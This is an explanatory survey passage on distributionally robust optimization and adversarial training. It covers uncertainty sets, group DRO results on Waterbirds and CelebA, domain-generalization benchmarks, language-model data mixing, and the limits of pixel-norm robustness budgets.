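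When the cost is plain distance, the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. Kuhn and colleagues list many linear prediction models for which this bound is exact. A chi-squared ball therefore penalizes differences in loss between the cases in the data, while a Wasserstein ball penalizes steep changes in loss around them. Reweighting the cases does not change Model B's average loss, because its loss is 0.18 on every case. The model may still fail on inputs slightly different from those in the data.

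### Adversarial training as DRO

The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ uses the $p$-th power of the distance as its transport cost and takes the $p$-th root of the total. As $p$ grows, long moves account for more of the total, and at order infinity only the longest move counts. A distribution $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ at order infinity if some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any point by more than $\varepsilon$.

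Suppose that the adversary may move inputs but not change labels. At order infinity the points don't share a budget, so the adversary can choose the worst allowed change for each input independently. No distribution in the ball can have a higher expected loss, because each of its points lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Hence

$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

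which is the objective that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training.

At a finite order, the radius limits an average of the sizes of the changes across the data. With order 1 and a radius of 8/255, an adversary could leave nine of every ten images unchanged and change the pixels of the tenth by up to 80/255. The finite-order ball contains every distribution in the infinite-order ball of the same radius, and many others, so a guarantee over the finite-order ball is stronger.

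### A penalty in place of a limit

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned the dual formula into a training method. They fix the price $\gamma$ in advance and minimize the average of

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

usually with squared Euclidean distance as the cost. For each training example, the method climbs from the original input towards the maximum and then updates the weights using the altered input. This differs from training with projected gradient descent only in that a rising charge, instead of a hard limit, holds the input near its starting point.

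If the loss is smooth and the penalty weight $\gamma$ is large enough to outweigh the loss's curvature, the function inside the supremum has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. A single peak also rules out ties between maximizers, which can make an adversarial training step raise the worst-case loss. Under these conditions, Sinha and colleagues proved that training approaches a stationary point of the penalized objective at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, up to an error from the inexact inner search.

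Suppose there is a single data point at 0, and the loss at a nearby point $z$ is $z+z^2$. If the penalty for moving the data point to $z$ is $3z^2$, the adversary maximizes $z-2z^2$, which peaks at $z=0.25$ with a value of 0.125. If the penalty's coefficient is below 1 instead of 3, the loss grows faster than the penalty and there is no maximum.

The method also gives a certificate. For any price, the dual formula without its infimum is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so with high probability

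$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_i)+\epsilon_n$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution behind the $n$ training examples, and $\epsilon_n$ covers sampling error. In the one-point example there is no sampling error, and the bound is $3\rho+0.125$:

| Radius | True worst-case loss | Certificate at price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.155 |
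| 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.605 |

The certificate is exact at 0.0625, the squared distance that the adversary moves at this price, and looser elsewhere.

The guarantee is narrower for real networks. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU because of its kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks. With the penalty they chose for MNIST, the penalized loss had a single peak for 98% of the training images. At low penalties, which allow large perturbations, the method loses its guarantee, and it did worse than other forms of adversarial training against large perturbations. They concede that $\epsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when plotting their certificates. Even a tight certificate bounds only an expected loss, whereas randomized smoothing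 can certify the prediction on an individual image.

### Mixtures of known groups

Sometimes an engineer knows which parts of the data are likely to become more common. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied *group DRO*, where each training example has a group label and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight falls on the worst group:

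$$\sup_{q}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]=\max_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]$$

For model A this gives 0.9. The set is wide because it allows any share of hard cases from 0% to 100%, but the adversary can't single out individual examples within a group. The model needs group labels only during training.

The algorithm starts with equal weights on the groups and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
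2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example, with a length proportional to the group's new weight.

With a step size of 1 and model A's losses, one draw from each group raises the hard group's weight from 0.5 to 0.69, and a second draw from each raises it to 0.83 if the model hasn't changed. In training, larger gradient steps on the hard group lower its loss, and the weights stop shifting once the losses are equal. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They proved that gradual reweighting converges for convex losses, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Gradual reweighting takes less than 5% more time than ordinary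 training.

Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight is a simpler alternative to DRO. For convex losses, some fixed weighting always has the DRO solution among its minimizers, but finding that weighting requires solving the DRO problem. For nonconvex losses, such a weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a problem with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. With strong regularization, group DRO has greatly improved deep networks' accuracy on their worst group.

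### New shapes of uncertainty set

Much recent work tries to remove implausible distributions from Wasserstein balls. Kharitenko and colleagues do this for problems where several quantities are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. If two such draws each have an expected square of at most $\rho$, and the loss is half their squared difference, the worst-case expected loss is $\rho$. An ordinary Wasserstein ball over pairs gives $2\rho$, because it also contains distributions in which the two draws always have opposite signs. Requiring independence makes the set non-convex, so the usual duality no longer applies, and Kharitenko and colleagues replace the problem with a sequence of easier upper bounds.

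A single transport budget can also be too permissive, since the adversary may use all of it in one region of the input space. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each region its own budget, so the dual has one multiplier per region. In simulations, their sets could lead to better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein balls, but Papagoudis and Boskos don't yet have a formula for how large the budgets must be for the sets to contain the true distribution with a given confidence.

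*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) combines several sources of data by building a set of distributions around each source and keeping only the distributions that lie in every set. If one source allows between 5% and 25% hard cases and another between 15% and 40%, the intersection allows 15% to 25%. Finding the intersection is easy with one number but hard in general. Known exact methods for Wasserstein balls must consider every combination of data points across sources, a billion combinations for three sources of 1,000 points each. The paper uses an approximation that splits into one problem per source and can train neural networks. For a classifier trained from noisy summary statistics, this approach roughly halved the shortfall from the best achievable performance, compared with using a single set.

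All three designs make the uncertainty set smaller. This reduces needless caution if the added assumptions are true, but the guarantee no longer covers cases that break them.

### How large should the radius be?

Much of the statistical theory of DRO treats the radius as an allowance for sampling error. The training set differs by chance from the distribution it was drawn from, and this difference shrinks as the sample grows. For chi-squared balls, Duchi and Namkoong use a radius proportional to $1/n$, with a constant that grows only logarithmically as the required confidence increases. The worst-case loss on the sample is then, up to a small error term, an upper bound on the true average risk.

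If the radius is, say, $6/n$, then with 1,000 examples it is 0.006, which lets the share of hard cases rise from 10% to 12.3%. Model A's worst-case loss is then 0.199, so DRO still selects it over model C. With 100,000 examples, the share can rise only to 10.2%.

This is the right behaviour if the model will face the same distribution that produced its training data. But if the share of hard cases may rise to 25%, the radius has to stay at 0.25 however much data one collects. The $6/n$ rule gives a radius that large for a sample of only 24 examples. Sagawa and colleagues note that DRO with a radius of order $1/n$ acts as a regularizer, while a larger radius can be too pessimistic.

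When the test distribution differs from the one that produced the training data, one has to choose both the set and its radius from knowledge of the likely change, because a larger training sample doesn't show how far apart the two distributions are. Şen and colleagues suggest a Wasserstein ball of order infinity for measurement noise with a known bound, a total variation ball for data with a known fraction of outliers, and a Wasserstein ball of order 2 for samples from a shifted population. The radius is then the noise bound, the fraction of outliers or the size of the shift.

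## Does distributionally robust optimization help deep networks under real shifts?

Group DRO can greatly improve a deep network's accuracy on its worst group if the training data have group labels and something stops the network from fitting every example. Without these conditions, DRO has often done no better than ordinary training.

### Why DRO can return the ordinary classifier

DRO over a divergence ball reweights individual cases, and a classifier is either right or wrong on each one. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) showed that, as a result, minimizing the worst-case error selects the same classifier as minimizing the ordinary error. The worst reweighting moves weight from correct cases to errors, and the amount it can move depends only on the error rate. A classifier with a higher ordinary error therefore has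 a higher worst-case error, until the worst case reaches 100%.

Suppose that the losses in the first section's example are error rates, so model A misclassifies 10% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, while model C misclassifies 20% of each. With a chi-squared radius of 0.25, the worst-case errors are

$$\text{A: } 0.18+\sqrt{0.25\times0.18\times0.82}\approx0.37\qquad\text{C: } 0.20+\sqrt{0.25\times0.20\times0.80}=0.40$$

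DRO now selects A, as ordinary training does. It selected C with the same radius in the previous section, where the adversary could single out the hard group. Here the adversary puts extra weight on errors in both groups. Group DRO still selects C because its adversary must reweight whole groups.

In practice, people train networks on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the error rate, but Hu and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a model that has a single numerical output, any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. Regression is different because the training loss is usually also the one that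 matters at test time.

### Networks that fit every training example

Many deep networks have enough parameters to fit all their training data. Once the loss on every training example is zero, every reweighted average is zero too, so the network minimizes both the average loss and the worst-case loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in some settings reweighting the examples also doesn't affect which of the many zero-loss solutions training reaches.

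The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and reweighting changes only the multiples. Take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and 0, and start with all parameters at zero. The trained parameters must have the form $a(1,0,1)+b(0,1,1)$, and only $a=2/3$ and $b=-1/3$ fit both examples. Reweighting therefore changes only the path that training takes to this solution.

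Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide fully connected networks, assuming that the example weights settle at positive values. Regularization can help only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Networks this wide behave almost like linear models, so the theorem is only a rough guide to ordinary networks.

### Group DRO with strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute correlates with the label. For Waterbirds, they pasted cutout photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide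 whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and the smallest group, implications with such a word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

They started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, which are now old models. The table gives accuracy on test data:

| Dataset and regularization | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
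|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
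| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO did not improve results here, although the result they report for Waterbirds rose by 17 points.

They then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger for CelebA and 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds, or stopped training on images after a single pass. A network under these limits can't fit everything, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group even in the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The limits also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's gains carried over to new images. (A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI.)

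The gap was still larger for small groups, at 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's loss, where $n$ is the group's size, gives small groups more priority. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

### Do the gains come from the objective or the group labels?

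Simpler methods can use the same group labels. Sagawa and colleagues also tried sampling every group equally often. After tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling thus achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training on both image datasets. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO did 11 points better than ordinary training.

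Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, also tried discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and added CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments. Their worst-group accuracies were:

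| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Equal group sizes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The three methods that train with group labels differ significantly only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are a useful cue in only a small share of its examples, so balancing by discarding data loses more than it gains. Group DRO can make a milder correction.

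All four methods, including ordinary training, used group labels in a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy for these choices instead, group DRO's mean fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, below the 73.5% for ordinary training tuned with group labels. The labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

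Without strong regularization, sampling the groups equally lost 12 points and group DRO lost about 10, but discarding examples to make the groups equal in size lost only 1.5. This fits the theory of reweighting, which assumes that every example keeps some weight. The theory doesn't cover discarded examples, because the network no longer has to fit them.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary networks often learn the relevant features despite spurious correlations in the training data. They trained one on a version of Waterbirds that had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% when the background was plain grey.

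They then replaced the last layer of ordinary networks with a new one fitted to a small, group-balanced part of the validation data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%. The worst-case objective was therefore unnecessary for learning the features on the two image datasets, where the problem lay mostly in how the last layer weighted them.

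Pretraining may have supplied some of these features, but Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without it. They joined an easy digit to a harder picture and could usually recover the harder picture's class from the network's internal features. The exception was when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the harder picture was a colour photograph.

### Domains that training did not include

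In the tests so far, the test groups also appear in the training data, so they lie inside the uncertainty set. Real shifts often bring new groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. In all, they trained 45,900 networks with nine methods. Mean accuracy depended on how they chose the settings:

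| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| Images from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 68.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any of these rules, which is unsurprising because a hidden domain is usually not a mixture of the training domains. The DomainNet dataset alone accounts for about 70% of group DRO's deficit in the first row.

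*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. In one task, the training and test photographs of 182 animal species come from different automatic cameras, and in another, the training and test images of tissue come from different hospitals. In a third, the training data are satellite images from before 2013 and the test data are images from 2016 onwards. Zhai and colleagues reviewed the comparisons on DomainBed and WILDS and report that in most cases neither reweighting nor DRO improved on ordinary training. Group DRO does help on CivilComments, another WILDS task, but the groups there depend on which identities a comment mentions, and the training data contain the same identities.

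### When nobody knows the groups

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) seems to remove the need for group labels. If every group makes up at least 10% of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the worst 10% of cases. Lowering that average therefore lowers a bound on the loss of every such group, including groups nobody has identified.

The worst cases may be errors in the data. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the correct pattern. The mislabelled cases then have the highest losses, and CVaR over the worst 10% gives them half of the training weight.

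In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst of four groups defined by race or sex, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. After Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 training examples, out of 5,049, that were hardest under ordinary training, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels badly hurt DRO but barely affected ordinary training. The label-flipping result is better evidence than the removal result, because the removed examples may have included members of a neglected group.

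The proposed remedy, DORO, ignores a fixed fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. It improved accuracy and stability in the original experiments, but high loss alone isn't enough to distinguish a mislabelled example from one in a neglected group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) reports that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even to estimate a mean.

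Researchers can also guess the groups from a network's errors. A method called Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a new one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, its mean worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, only 0.6 points above ordinary training, while sampling the classes equally gave 76.2%.

Rough knowledge of the groups helps much more. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Training with these groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

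### Language models

When a language model makes only one pass over its pretraining data, it doesn't fit every example, so reweighting can still change the result. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes DoReMi, a 2023 method that trains a small model with group DRO over domains of text and uses the resulting weights to choose the data for a larger model. DoReMi's adversary weights domains by how far the small model's loss exceeds a reference model's. This excess loss is close to regret, so a domain that is hard for every model doesn't automatically get the most weight.

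Recent work often treats DoReMi as a baseline to improve on. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that DoReMi's domain weights are sensitive to the length of training or slow to converge. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes large swings in the weights to noisy losses during a single pass. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), researchers commonly judge a mixture by its loss on held-out data. That loss is a single average, so it can't show whether the worst domain improved.

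In preference training, researchers disagree about what the uncertainty set should contain. Most of this work builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses labeled with the better one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to guard against changes in the prompts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against changes in preferences instead. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the set should cover only the preference labels, because developers control the prompts and responses they train on, and more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people prefer. But a set that covers only labels offers no protection if users later ask new kinds of questions. *TPO* (2026) covers shifts in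 groups, prompts and preferences together, and reports matching or beating standard DPO and earlier robust versions.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,100 reasoning problems. They grouped the problems by difficulty, measured by how often the current model solved them at least once in eight attempts. One version of their method gives more weight to groups with high losses. The other gives some groups more attempts per problem while keeping the average number of attempts fixed.

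The measure was pass@8, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. Reweighting raised pass@8 by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% at the three model sizes, compared with GRPO, a standard training method. Reallocating attempts raised it by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

These scores are averages, and the groups change as the model improves, so they don't show protection for any fixed group. Extra weight can't help with problems that the model never solves. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, so if all of them fail, every score is zero and the problem provides no reward signal. Panaganti and colleagues found that weight moved towards problems at the edge of the model's ability, which resembles a curriculum more than training for the worst case.

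## How narrow are the uncertainty sets used in practice?

Most adversarial training on colour images uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or 4/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 3.1% or 1.6% of its range. These sets leave out most of the ways two photographs of the same object differ. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel next to a sharp edge white, a change about 32 times the larger budget. Making a picture 10% brighter changes a mid-grey pixel by about 13/255. A rotation, a new background or a drawing in place of a photograph usually changes many pixels by far more.

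The uncertainty sets are also narrow compared with the distances between whole images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 4/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 6.1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

The budgets are small partly because adversarial training reuses the original label for the altered image, which is safe only if no allowed change alters the right answer. Experiments show that networks trained on a narrow set often do not perform well outside it.

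### Conflicts between kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. In their model, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are mostly noise but lean slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

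An L-infinity adversary with a budget of 0.06 can move this sum by 600, which reverses it, but hardly affects the strong feature. An L1 adversary, whose changes can total at most 2, can flip the strong feature but move the sum by only 2. A classifier therefore needs the strong feature against the L-infinity adversary and the weak features against the L1 adversary. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, and always giving the same answer already achieves 50%. They found nearly the same conflict between L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts.

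A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the adversary could choose between L-infinity and L1 changes for each image, and to 8.7% when it could choose between L-infinity changes and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels.

Training on the more damaging of the two changes for each image raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. For the L-infinity and L1 pair, 66.2% would have been possible if robustness to one had not reduced robustness to the other. The jointly trained networks had 100% accuracy on the training data, so they met the worst-case goal there but not on new images. Combining a weaker rotation with a weaker L-infinity change also did more damage than choosing between the two at full strength, and cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Listing the kinds of change to resist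 therefore doesn't cover mixtures of them, and training takes more computation as the list grows.

### Attacks that training did not include

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with eight attacks. Six of these count as unforeseen for a network trained on L-infinity or L2 changes: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, and simulated fog, snow and textured noise. The score for each attack compares a network's accuracy across six attack strengths with the best accuracy reached by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the two are equal.

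| L-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks outside its uncertainty set: training with a budget of 4/255 triples the score on unforeseen attacks. But raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers that score by almost five points, even as the L-infinity score rises by 17. Someone who tested only with L-infinity attacks would therefore choose the network that does worse on unforeseen attacks.

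Training on L2 changes gave a mean score of up to 50.7, and training on both L2 and L-infinity changes gave 50.9 with twice the computation. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits without an adversary. It raised the mean score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2, a much smaller gain than adversarial training gives, but it also slightly improved clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers.

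### Distance as people see it

Another approach is to replace the pixel norm with a distance closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran both images through a neural network and measured how far apart its internal activations were:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Here $\phi$ collects the activations of all layers, after rescaling. In a test of this distance, people saw pairs of original and altered images for one second each and judged whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference.

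They then trained networks against the worst change within a limit on this distance. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The strengths of the five ordinary attacks (L-infinity, L2, JPEG, spatial warping and recolouring) were set so that people found them about equally noticeable.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | Worst of five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
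| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best accuracy against the five attacks without using any of them in training. However, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022, *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*) point out that the perceptual set contains much of the other five sets. The improvement is therefore better evidence for choosing a wider set than for robustness to attacks outside it. The last column supports this reading, because the network still failed on almost every image when the search covered the perceptual set more thoroughly than training had.

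### A bound on what is lost outside the set

Dai and colleagues asked when robustness over a training set of changes $S$ should extend to a larger set $T$ that contains it. They split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier on top, and defined the *variation* of the features as the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over inputs:

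$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

If $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the worst-case risks over the two sets, then

$$R_T-R_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and $\rho$ how fast the loss can change with the output. The proof is short. The worst input in $S$ also lies in $T$, so its features can't be further from those of the worst input in $T$ than the variation allows, and the loss can't grow by more than $\rho\sigma$ times that distance.

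A developer who doesn't know $T$ can't compute this bound. It becomes useful only if variation over $S$ limits variation over $T$, which Dai and colleagues proved for certain linear feature extractors and $L_p$ sets. If $S$ contains only the unaltered input, as in ordinary training, the variation over $S$ is always zero and gives no information about the variation over $T$.

For deep networks, they could only measure the relationship. Across 315 saved versions of their L-infinity networks, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. For networks trained on L2 changes of up to 0.5, adding L-infinity changes of 8/255 multiplied it by up to about 16. A network's features can therefore be very stable over one small set and much less stable over another.

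Adding a penalty on variation to adversarial training improved robustness to changes outside the uncertainty set used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 had 47.5% accuracy under that attack, 4.4% when the adversary could also warp the image, and 2.5% when it could also use larger L-infinity changes, L2 changes and recolouring. With the penalty, accuracy against all these attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6% and accuracy under the training attack rose to 48.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be quite loose and may predict losses poorly. It helps explain why smooth features improve robustness, but a developer couldn't use it to certify a network against unknown changes.

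### Natural changes

Most images a classifier will be used on are new photographs, not adversarially optimized ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. One of their natural test sets, ImageNetV2, was made by repeating the procedure used to create the original ImageNet test set.

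More accurate models usually do better on every test set, so comparing raw scores on a new test set would not separate robustness from overall accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to 78 models with no special robustness training, and used it to predict a model's accuracy on the new test set from its accuracy on the old one. A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the new set minus this prediction. For example, if ordinary models with 75% accuracy on the old set usually get 63% on the new one, a model that gets 75% on the old set and 65% on the new one has an effective robustness of two points.

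Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with robustness to L2 and L-infinity attacks. A model's robustness to small adversarial changes was therefore almost no help in predicting how it would handle the new photographs.

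There were two partial exceptions. When the test used the worst frame from a short stretch of video, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ by small changes. But adversarial training had lowered the models' accuracy before the shift, so on the worst frame they were still, on average, 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same kind. On ImageNet-R, which contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart. Adversarial training can sometimes help with a shift far outside its uncertainty set, but we can't predict which shift from the budget.

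Taori and colleagues found that training on much more data helped most consistently, but even this closed little of the accuracy gap on ImageNetV2. In the best case, the gap shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Their models are now old, and they had no DRO models trained on ImageNet to test.

### When the set is too wide

A wider set can also contain inputs whose correct label has changed, and training then rewards the model for giving the wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this on MNIST, where budgets are much larger than on colour photographs. They altered digits within the budget to look like other digits, partly with a program and partly by hand, and asked people to label the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least about 70% of people agreed on a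 new label.

With a budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues had used, 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones changed their label. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. One model was certified, for the larger budget, to keep the correct original label on 87% of test images under any allowed change. This model agreed with people on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep the original label even when the change had turned the digit into a different one, such as a 3 into a 5.

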